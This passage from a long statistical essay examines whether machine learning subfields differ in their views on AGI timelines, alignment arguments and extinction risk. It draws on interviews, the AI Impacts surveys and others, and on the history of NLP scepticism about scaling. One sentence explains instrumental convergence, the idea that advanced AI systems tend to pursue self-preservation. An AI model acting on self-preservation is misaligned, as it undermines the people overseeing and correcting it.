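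Subfield explains about 7% of the variance here. Some of that is probably due to chance, since splitting the researchers at random into two groups of this size would explain about 2.5% on average.

Knowing a person's field helps only slightly in guessing whether they rejected the argument. Of the 41 people, 18 rejected it and 23 did not. Without knowing their fields, the best strategy is to guess that nobody rejected it, which is right 23 times. Guessing that everyone in vision rejected it and nobody in RL did is right 12 + 14 = 26 times. That is three more correct guesses, and even this overstates the gain, because the rule was chosen and tested on the same 41 answers.

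These sums treat the 41 as different people, but some may have been counted twice. The twelve profile groups add up to 171, while only 91 people answered the question on instrumental incentives, so the average person had almost two labels. Anyone with both the vision and RL labels would add the same answer to both groups, bringing the two percentages closer. The gap between people with only one of the two labels may therefore be a little wider than 27 points, but that comparison would include fewer people.

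Across the whole sample, none of the five subfields had a statistically significant correlation with accepting either argument. With about 90 people, that means each subfield explained less than roughly 4% of the variance. University ranking was a stronger predictor. Academics at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37, or about 14% of the variance.

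Familiarity with the arguments might explain part of the gap between vision and RL. RL researchers were more likely than others to have heard of AI alignment, whichever subfield label Shermohammed used. Vision researchers, by the interview label, were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. People who had heard of AI safety were more likely to accept the alignment argument, though the link was weak.

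### Timelines

Shermohammed could classify 93 people's answers on when AGI would arrive:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| In under 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| A very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |

None of the NLP researchers, who worked most closely with language models, was among the 19 who gave under 50 years. But there were only about a dozen NLP researchers, so this could have happened by chance. If 11 of the 93 were picked at random, the probability that none would be among the 19 is 6.9% (74/93 × 73/92 and so on, for 11 fractions). For 12 people, it is 5.3%.

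That would be fairly good evidence if anyone had predicted the NLP result in advance. But Shermohammed looked at twelve profile groups, any of which could have had no short timelines. Given the groups' sizes, about 0.8 of them would have none on average by chance alone. Two groups had none, since none of the 13 or so optimisation researchers gave a short timeline either.

The sorting rule may have hidden one or two short timelines. When someone gave several answers, Shermohammed recorded a wide range if any of them was one, and otherwise the soonest date. Four people who mentioned a date within 50 years were counted as "a very wide range", and one of them could have been a language researcher.

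The absence of short timelines is consistent with the Metasurvey, in which 57% of language researchers called recent large models significant steps towards AGI. A researcher could hold that view and still expect AGI to be a century away.

Vision researchers were more likely than others to say that AGI would never happen. The vision label had a correlation of −0.33 with believing that AGI would arrive, which corresponds to about 11% of the variance. This was the strongest link in the interviews between any field and any belief about AGI or its dangers, but it was statistically significant only with the profile labels.

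Across the whole sample, the most common reason people gave for saying AGI would never happen was that they couldn't see it coming out of current progress. In the talk, Gates reported several other reasons, for example that machines lack human creativity, or that an AI would need a body and perhaps a childhood like a human one. By the interview labels, none of the five roboticists simply said that AGI would never happen, though the objection about needing a body might seem natural for a roboticist. More than a quarter of random groups of five would also contain no one who gave that answer. By the profile labels, at least one roboticist did say never.

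### Multiple comparisons

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That standard works for a single test, but with 20 independent tests and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. It arises quickly in a study of subfields, because five subfields make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on two arguments takes 20 tests.

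Including those with the profile labels, Shermohammed calculated about 360 correlations between 30 facts about the interviewees, such as field, country and seniority, and 12 measures of what they said or did. About 18 of these would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The actual number was 26, and Shermohammed warned readers that calling them significant would not really be fair.

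The Bonferroni correction, a common way to account for running many tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 360 tests, a result passes only if chance would produce it less than about 0.014% of the time. Two correlations pass. Both show that inference researchers were more likely to have heard of AI alignment, and neither involves researchers' beliefs.

The link between working in vision and doubting AGI does not pass when all 360 tests are counted. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about once in 730 tests, so the chance of finding at least one among 360 is around 40% if the tests were independent. But 360 may be too strict a count if the question is only whether any of the twelve fields differed on whether AGI would arrive. That question involves 12 tests, and the chance of a result that strong among them is under 2%. The vision result looks real on that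 narrower question, and of the field differences in these interviews, it most deserves another test with a larger sample.

### From conversations to codes

Gates often argued back during the interviews, and some interviewees changed their minds. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. The answers therefore partly reflect how each conversation went, and comparing subfields would be misleading if Gates pressed some kinds of researcher harder than others.

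Shermohammed had to reduce these shifting answers to one per person, and counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. Of the 95 people who answered the question about the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point and 55 called it valid, so at least 18 said both. The opposite rule, counting anyone who ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it, would raise the overall rejection rate from 42% to 61%. If vision researchers were merely less inclined to concede a point in conversation, the first rule would make them look unusually sceptical.

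One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the tagging. Gates helped and occasionally made corrections but did not check everything. The tagging was not blinded, so the tagger could know who had said what. A tagger who expected safety researchers to agree and vision researchers to be dismissive might have read ambiguous remarks that way, perhaps without noticing. Nobody has measured how often a second tagger would have chosen the same tags, but 83 of the interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so someone could still check most of the tagging.

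Gates also chose which questions to ask partly by how interested the person seemed. This hardly affects the results on timelines and the two arguments, since at least 91 people responded to each of those questions. It matters much more for the question of whether researchers would work on alignment themselves, which only 55 people answered. Gates tended not to ask it of people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them. Language researchers showed the most interest of any field, despite their scepticism about the arguments, but only six of the twelve answered.

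Gates later examined the results, along with data from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, to see which researchers might be receptive to alignment work. Gates found the results by field much more chaotic than anything else in the study and did not trust most of them. Even so, Gates planned to contact more researchers in RL and inference and expected to be less interested in those in vision and optimisation. That may be a sensible way to decide whom to email first, because a wrong guess does little harm, but a claim about what a whole subfield believes would need much stronger evidence.

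## What do the large surveys show when they are split by subfield?

The biggest subfield groups in the 97 interviews had about 20 people each. Surveys of AI researchers have drawn hundreds or thousands of responses, enough in principle to detect much smaller differences, but the published comparisons are mostly by country, employer and seniority. The few rough comparisons by field suggest that researchers' forecasts vary less with subfield than with the wording of the question, and that AI safety researchers differ from other experts far more than the subfields differ from one another.

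### The 2022 AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. For the round described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and received 738 responses. Ash Jafari later split the public data by field and other traits in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post meant to help bring more people into AI safety research. Jafari compared the fields on four measures:

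- the share who thought society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now (69% of all respondents)
- the share who gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, assuming that it will exist (at least half)
- the share who gave at least a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power (at least half)
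- the share who gave at least a 5% chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI (at least half, with a median answer of 10%)

Jafari published the results by field only as bar charts. The written summary covers employer, seniority, place of study and how much people had thought about HLMI, but not field.

Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* based its ranking of fields on these four charts and five more from the interviews, and put RL and inference above computer vision and optimisation. Language, theory and near-term safety researchers had "relatively complicated profiles".

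This ranking resembles the interview results but doesn't confirm them, because Gates combined the two sources and did not say which impression came from which. The survey and the interviews also drew on nearly the same pool of people, since most interviewees had submitted papers to the same two conferences in the same year. At least one person, David Duvenaud, took part in both. His interview is public, and AI Impacts thanks him among its survey participants.

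### Why the field charts are weak evidence

Gates sorted the survey respondents into fields by hand for Jafari, who warned that Gates did this "very quickly" and was not an expert. If someone had several labels, Jafari used only the first, so a researcher labelled "robotics, reinforcement learning" would count as a roboticist. One category combined trustworthy AI, ethics, fairness and short-term safety, and another combined commercial applications with data analysis. Sorting mistakes would tend to hide real differences between fields.

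The groups must also have been small. AI Impacts gave many of its questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, so only 149 people answered the general question on extinction in 2022 and 162 answered the one on losing control. The table below shows the group sizes that would result if respondents were divided equally among ten fields. The last column shows how large the gap between two fields would have to be for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if about half of people accept the statement.

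| Question | Answers | People per field | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI advances, 2022 | 149 | 15 | 51 points |
| Extinction from failure to control AI, 2022 | 162 | 16 | 49 points |
| HLMI extremely bad, 2022 | 559 | 56 | 26 points |
| HLMI extremely bad, 2023 | 2,704 | 270 | 12 points |

The interviews found a 27-point gap between vision and RL researchers on the alignment argument. The 2022 survey could probably have detected a gap that large on the HLMI question, but would usually have missed it on the two extinction questions. Because fields differ in size, comparisons involving the smaller ones would be even less likely to detect such a gap.

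The error bars on Jafari's charts make differences between groups look more certain than they are. The bars extend one standard error on either side of each percentage. When two bars of equal length barely miss overlapping, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, yet many readers assume that two groups differ if their bars don't overlap.

The 5% threshold can also exaggerate differences between subfields, because 5% was the median answer to two of the questions. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave at least 10%. About a fifth of respondents therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. If vision researchers tended to write 4% and RL researchers 5%, the chart would show a wide gap between the two groups even though they almost agreed.

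Some of Jafari's other results, which rest on larger groups, also call for caution. Academics were significantly more concerned than industry researchers about existential risk, but industry researchers were significantly more concerned about humans failing to control AI. Different people answered the two questions, so chance is at least as likely as a real difference to explain the reversal. In the much larger 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among both academics and industry researchers.

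The difference by place of study was not clearly replicated either. Jafari found that researchers with a first degree from North America gave significantly higher chances of HLMI turning out badly than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. A year later, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome among people from Asia, North America and elsewhere. For extinction, the median was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. The two analyses don't flatly contradict each other, because medians can conceal differences. Still, comparisons among ten or so small fields are less reliable than comparisons among three continents.

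### The 2023 survey and its six venues

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as in 2022. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. They did not recruit from specialist conferences on language, vision, robotics or learning theory, such as ACL, CVPR, ICRA and COLT.

RL researchers had no conference of their own comparable to CVPR in 2022, so the survey probably covered them better than it covered subfields that had one. The vision researchers it did reach may think more like other machine learning researchers than those who publish only at CVPR do. If so, even a perfect split of the survey by subfield would understate the differences between subfields.

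Grace and colleagues made one comparison between venues. They checked whether the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML differed from the full sample, because the earlier rounds had covered only those two conferences. Opinions were very similar where they checked, so the wider choice of venues is unlikely to have caused the aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI to move from 2060 to 2047. The similarity is also mild evidence against large differences between fields, since AAAI and IJCAI publish a good deal of work on planning and logic that rarely appears at ICML. But the full sample included the NeurIPS and ICML respondents, so the comparison would have shrunk any difference between them and everyone else.

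Grace and colleagues asked respondents about their main area of AI to find out whether progress there had sped up, but did not publish views on HLMI or extinction by area. They also compared a sample of people who replied with a sample of those who didn't, by gender, region, career stage, citations and employer. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited. They did not compare the two samples by subfield, so it is unknown whether, for example, roboticists ignored the invitation more often than language researchers.

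Seniority, another ordinary trait, explains little of the variation in researchers' answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The figure was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their field and 48% among those with at least 20 years. The median respondent had spent five years in the field, so the gap between the newer and the more experienced half was probably about seven points. That gap explains roughly half of one per cent of the variance in whether respondents gave at least a 5% chance.

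Two of the paper's figures on prior thought can't be right as printed. A table gives the share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10% as 71% among people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 34% among those who had thought little, which would make prior thought a much stronger predictor. But another table gives the first group a median of 5%, so no more than half of them can have answered above 10%. The two groups' medians on extinction, 9% and 5%, are a safer guide.

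### A similar survey with different wording

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of 296 researchers, also recruited from NeurIPS and ICML. It set a lower bar for human-level machine intelligence, requiring machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than at every task.

A survey run between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, whereas AI Impacts found 5% both times. AI Impacts warns that much of the other survey's data is not directly comparable with its own because the questions were worded differently. Since the AI Impacts figure was the same before and after, the wording is a more likely explanation for the gap than a temporary drop in concern. If vision researchers had answered the other survey's questionnaire and language researchers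 had answered AI Impacts', the language researchers might have looked more than twice as worried even though the two groups agreed.

### The UCL survey and the figure of 3%

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a survey that received 4,260 responses, more than AI Impacts had received. They sampled authors in four arXiv categories, which let them reach people who publish only at specialist conferences. Three percent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry about AI.

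That figure can be consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction, depending on the question. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to choose their greatest concern, while AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome was. A vision researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity and be certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election. She would tell AI Impacts "10%" and could reasonably tell UCL that her main worry was disinformation. If every respondent thought as she does, the median chance of extinction would be 10%, and no one would name existential risk as their main worry.

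The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario.

The 3% is therefore poor evidence that researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, and the 5% is poor evidence that they worry about it a lot. A comparison of subfields could mislead in the same way. Language researchers might name existential risk less often than roboticists only because their own work raises more immediate concerns, such as chatbots that invent facts.

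O'Donovan and colleagues tested for differences by five variables but not by subfield, although the arXiv categories could have served as rough subfield labels. If the respondents were spread evenly over the four categories, each would contain about 1,065 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about six percentage points between two categories on an evenly divided question.

Low participation could still distort such a comparison. In its *FAQ* on survey methods, AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and criticises the UCL team for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts was defending its own work against a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large enough to matter.

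### Researchers grouped by conference

Two older surveys recruited separate groups of experts and published a forecast for each. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including attendees of two AGI conferences and the 100 most-cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) compared AI researchers with robotics experts in early 2017. Both surveys asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

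| Survey | Group | Respondents | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AGI conference attendees | 72 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh | AI researchers | 200 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh | Robotics experts | 101 | 2065 | 2118 |

The median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was ten years earlier among people at the AGI conferences than among the most-cited authors. The mean dates, which a few very late answers pull upwards, were almost the same, at 2073 and 2072. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The AGI group gave an average chance of 24% that the long-run effect would be extremely bad, and the most-cited authors gave 8%.

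AGI was not a subfield in the same sense as vision or robotics. Müller and Bostrom described the people who used the term as a small minority who believed the time had come to pursue general AI directly, while most researchers worked on specific problems. People who attend AGI conferences have usually already decided that AGI is worth taking seriously, so comparing their views with those of other researchers reveals little about whether daily research changes people's beliefs.

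Walsh's comparison is closer to what is needed, since people seldom become roboticists because of their views about AGI. The two groups' estimates differed by only four years for a 50% chance and nine years for a 90% chance. Individual estimates usually span many decades, so with 301 people, differences of this size could easily be random variation.

The similarity is a little surprising, because roboticists know how hard it is to make a machine handle unfamiliar objects, and most professions involve some physical work. Grace and colleagues suggested that people may be more likely to think of physical work when asked about automating occupations than when asked about tasks, which could be one reason they give much later dates for occupations. Walsh asked about professions, so the AI researchers may also have been thinking of physical work. A question about "tasks" or "intelligence" might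 have separated the two groups more. Walsh also treated AI researchers as a single group, so his results don't show whether language, vision and RL researchers gave different answers.

The gap between AI researchers and roboticists is small beside other differences in forecasts of human-level AI:

| Comparison | Difference in the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| AI researchers and robotics experts (Walsh) | 4 years |
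| AGI conference attendees and most-cited authors (Müller and Bostrom) | 10 years |
| First degree in Asia and first degree elsewhere (Grace and colleagues) | 11 years |
| Survey in 2022 and survey in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 13 years |
| Asking for years and asking for probabilities (Grace and colleagues) | 17 years |
| All tasks and all occupations (Grace and colleagues) | 69 years |

These surveys use different definitions and average their responses differently, so only the rough order of the figures means much. But the wording of the question is a better predictor of the date a survey reports than whether its respondents build robots.

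### Safety researchers and everyone else

Safety researchers clearly differed from everyone else in Field's 2025 survey, which makes it a useful benchmark. Profession explained a little under a fifth of the variance in views on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, even though safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample. By a rough calculation, it would have explained around 40% if half the sample had been safety researchers and the other half academics.

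By comparison, the difference between vision and RL researchers in the interviews explained about 7% of the variance in responses to the alignment argument. Those two groups were almost equal in size. The divide between safety researchers and academics would explain more than five times as much if those groups were also equal in size. The two surveys asked different questions, so the exact ratio isn't important, but the gap is too large to come only from the different questions.

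A few safety researchers could also make a whole subfield look worried. AI Impacts thinks that people who work on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to answer its surveys. There are too few of them to shift the overall median much, but in a field with 15 respondents, adding three safety researchers who all gave at least a 5% chance of extinction could raise the share giving that answer from 50% to nearly 60%. Safety researchers may be especially common in RL, because a lot of early technical work on alignment was about agents that pursue rewards.

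Field's results also fit the idea that exposure to arguments about AI risk matters more than subfield. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Exposure might also explain part of the gap between vision and RL researchers in the interviews, though people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

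### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The headline results of the more recent surveys do not include a breakdown by machine learning subfield. In the 2025 panel survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. A breakdown could show whether the minority with more faith in scaling were mostly language researchers, but the groups would be small, with only about 95 people in each if the 475 respondents were split evenly among the five subfields.

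The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts new questions to a panel of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert on the panel expects AI to have an effect by 2040 comparable to that of a "technology of the century". The institute recruited computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, so its groups can be used to compare professions but not subfields such as vision and language. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, the panel could eventually show whether those who change their line of work also change their views.

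Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers instead of by a label chosen in advance. A researcher can then check whether a subfield is unusually common in any group, without deciding beforehand which single belief matters most.

Differences between subfields measured in 2022 may also have disappeared, if views on risk have shifted as much as more recent figures suggest. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The two surveys used different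 questions and samples, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of change.

AI Impacts is probably in the best position to run a proper test. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports results from its latest survey round, in 2024. AI Impacts has kept nearly all its questions the same from year to year, and the 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds have about 5,100 responses between them. If an analyst could label most of those respondents by subfield and adjust for the year, ten equally sized subfields would have around 500 people each. On a question that everyone answered, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point gap between any two subfields, a third of the gap between vision and RL researchers in the interviews.

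## Why did language researchers doubt scaling, and what has happened since?

Only 17% of the language researchers in the 2022 Metasurvey thought scaling up established techniques could solve every important problem in NLP. Part of the explanation is that language researchers had changed their main method twice since the 1980s, and many expected to change it again. They also knew in detail how language models fail.

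### From grammars to neural networks

Until about 1990, most language researchers wrote grammar rules by hand. Under one such rule, a plural sentence might consist of a plural noun phrase and a plural verb phrase, which further rules would break down into words. In the 1990s, statistical methods displaced these grammars. The n-gram model, a typical example, counts how often short runs of words occur in a large collection of text and uses the counts to predict the next word. Kenneth Church recalled in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that he and his allies had only wanted to make some room for statistical work, but ended up leaving little for other approaches.

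They succeeded partly by choosing easier problems. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet in the hallway are missing", a model that predicts each word from the previous two has only "the hallway" to go on, and will probably predict "is". The hand-written rule gets the verb right however far it is from "keys", because it marks the whole sentence as plural. The linguist Noam Chomsky had raised this objection to n-grams in the 1950s. He also proved that no system with a fixed amount of memory can handle clauses nested inside one another without limit. Church accepted both points but replied that such cases are uncommon, and that attempts to handle them had usually broken more sentences than they fixed.

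Still, Church expected Chomsky's objections to matter more over time, because only the hard cases would be left once researchers had dealt with the easy ones. He also thought that fashion in the field alternated between data and theory every couple of decades, with data dominant in the 1950s, theory in the 1970s and data again in the 1990s. On that pattern, theory would return in the 2010s. Church put a question mark after this forecast and admitted that he had drawn the oscillation to make a point, without fitting it to data.

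In the 2010s, researchers tackled long-distance connections with neural networks instead of grammars. The transformer, a type of network that a Google team introduced in 2017, can relate any word in a passage to any other and learns from data which relations matter. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that one of the transformer's inventors had been "almost trolling" his audience by stressing how little the design owed to any insight about language. Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, still considers it conceptually the wrong model for language, but he hadn't realised how much it could do with enough data.

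Language researchers also had a practical reason to accept deep learning more slowly than computer vision researchers did. In an essay in Nautilus, the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning agreed with the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan that deep learning's results were less convincing in language than in vision. At the time, error rates on the harder language tasks had not fallen dramatically.

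### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known theoretical case against expecting too much of language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguished form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate:

**M ⊆ E × I**

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of all pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model trained only to predict text is given many examples of e and none of i, so they concluded that it cannot learn the relation between them.

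They illustrated the argument with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes good at predicting their replies, though it has never seen anything they write about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. Small talk goes well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, "Cool idea, great job!" satisfies her. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. The argument doesn't depend on the amount of text, so listening for longer would not have helped.

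Bender and Koller had already heard several replies from colleagues. One was that public collections of computer code include tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, so a model trained on code could learn something about what programs do as well as what they look like. Bender and Koller conceded this but argued that a developer would first have to equip the model to recognise the tests. Their concession may also apply to ordinary text, which contains similar clues, such as comments under an online recipe reporting what happened when readers doubled the salt. Julian Michael, later the first author of the Metasurvey, wrote a paper-length reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*, and Bender corrected some of his misunderstandings in a draft.

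The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn some meaning from photographs or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. Companies now train chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so the argument as originally stated no longer applies to these chatbots.

It is also unclear how much the argument implies about what a model can do. Bender and Koller considered what it would mean if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If so, someone could accept the whole argument and still expect language models to take over most office work.

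The bear example, however, does include a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller put the islander's plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did much better on questions of this general kind. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, told Quanta Magazine that he gave GPT-3 some logic questions to prove to his group that it was a party trick. GPT-3 had learned only from text, but Potts said he had to admit that it was much more than a party trick.

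### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the field's history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately ...". In Sutton's account, researchers who build their own knowledge into a system get quick results and the satisfaction of seeing their ideas work, but their progress later levels off. As computing power gets cheaper, people using simpler methods with far more of it overtake them.

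Language was one of Sutton's main examples. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams using statistical models that did more computation. Sutton saw the later move to deep learning as another step in the same direction, whereas Church had seen each change as part of a back-and-forth between approaches.

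The three arguments imply different results for larger models. If Church is right, progress should slow after the easy gains until researchers bring theory back. If Bender and Koller are right, more text will make a model more fluent without teaching it what words mean, so it should keep failing in unfamiliar situations. If Sutton is right, performance should keep rising as long as the method can use more computing power, and a built-in grammar would eventually get in the way.

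Sutton's evidence is one-sided. His examples (chess, Go, speech and vision) are all cases in which the general method won, and he doesn't discuss general methods that researchers scaled up without success. He does note that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, which suggests that the right assumptions can remain useful as computing power increases.

His lesson is also weaker than the Metasurvey's scaling statement, which Michael and colleagues described as a strong version of it. Sutton recommended search and learning in general and did not claim that the methods of 2019 were enough. A researcher could accept everything he wrote and still disagree with the statement because they thought nobody had yet invented the right general method.

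### What the systems of 2022 showed their builders

The language models of 2022 wrote fluently but were often wrong. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that about two-thirds of the common-sense knowledge she got from GPT-3 was good. Researchers who tested thousands of outputs were bound to notice the other third, which people who read only a few impressive samples could easily miss.

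Language researchers had also learned to distrust high test scores. BERT, the Google transformer that dominated the field from 2018, did very well on a common test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Bender and Koller described a study in which a team built pairs of sentences that shared words, but the second did not follow from the first, such as "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" and "The nurse thanked the pilot". BERT's accuracy fell well below chance on these pairs because it had been relying largely on overlapping words. On another test, which measured reasoning about arguments, its accuracy dropped to chance when researchers added slightly altered versions of the questions that contained a negation.

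Models were also reaching high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems, more quickly than before. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. One recalled that the field had spent about 20 years improving at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Models now reached "superhuman" scores on new benchmarks within a few years or even months. Yet when asked what it meant to solve a problem, most participants said that a dataset could be solved but a problem rarely or never could.

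Close knowledge of failures like these could lead a researcher to expect AGI later. A researcher who has seen several high scores turn out to rest on shortcuts will trust the next one less than an outsider would. The researcher also knows of many separate faults, in arithmetic, negation, factual accuracy and so on. If each needs its own fix, and each fix takes a few years, AGI must be a long way off.

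The field's history would have encouraged the same caution. Church quoted a 1960 forecast that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. Two periods of reduced funding followed, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

But a list of faults shows how good a system is now, not how fast it is improving. Choi rated GPT-2's common-sense knowledge as close to zero, and GPT-3 came out less than a year and a half later. The faults may also share a cause, so one improvement could remove many of them. Iz Beltagy, then at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day.

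Samuel Bowman, later the Metasurvey's senior author, used to check the results that people submitted to a popular benchmark, and he noticed that more and more of the best ones came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He concluded that very capable general systems were on the way. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist in the same subfield, saw the same boom but decided that building another benchmark for GPT-3 would amount to testing a company's product for free.

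### How the doubts have fared

The best language models of late 2026 write and test large programs, work on long tasks as agents and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They still make confident factual mistakes. Whether this progress counts against the 83% who rejected the scaling statement depends on how much of it came from scaling up "established existing techniques".

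Transformers got much better without new breakthroughs, though according to Bowman, researchers in the years after BERT had assumed they wouldn't. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 but had a very similar design, so most of its improvement must have come from scale.

After GPT-3, the causes are harder to separate, because developers made models larger and changed the way they trained them at the same time:

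| Technique | What it involves | Status at the time of the survey (May–June 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger-scale pre-training | Predicting the next word with more text, computing power and parameters | Established |
| Training on human feedback | Rewarding the answers that people prefer | Older idea, newly applied to general-purpose language models |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Getting the model to write out intermediate steps | A few months old |
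| Compute-optimal training | Choosing the best balance between model size and amount of text | A few months old |
| RL for reasoning | Rewarding long worked solutions when the final answer is correct | Not yet in use in leading models |

If "established" means only the first row, the doubters have a good case. OpenAI came close to testing this in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which it presented mainly as the result of larger-scale pre-training. GPT-4.5 was better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model, but much worse than o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length. For this kind of problem, RL training helped far more than scaling up pre-training.

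Someone could also argue that everything in the table was established, since reinforcement learning is decades old and the last row combines it with large language models, which already existed. On that reading, the evidence favours the believers in scaling much more, but it still doesn't prove them right, because the statement required scaling to solve *any* important problem, and some remain. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gave Quanta Magazine the example of a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie. A literal translation into Hindi is of little use to children who have never heard of the dish, and adapting the problem takes cultural knowledge. The doubters haven't been proved right either, since the statement allowed for all the computing power and data that could exist this century.

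It is too early to say whether the 17% result was right or wrong. The narrower view that developers would need more than bigger versions of the same models has held up fairly well. But a language researcher who held it could still have badly misjudged how soon progress would come, because the missing technique arrived quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with RL to reason at length, in September 2024, a little over two years after the survey.

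Linguistic structure has not returned as expected so far. None of the techniques in the table relies on a theory of grammar, and all of them fit Sutton's description of general methods that benefit from more computation. The half of respondents who thought explicit structure would be necessary for some important problem could still be right about an unsolved problem. The 61% who expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the most-cited systems of 2030 could also still be right, since 2030 is a few years away.

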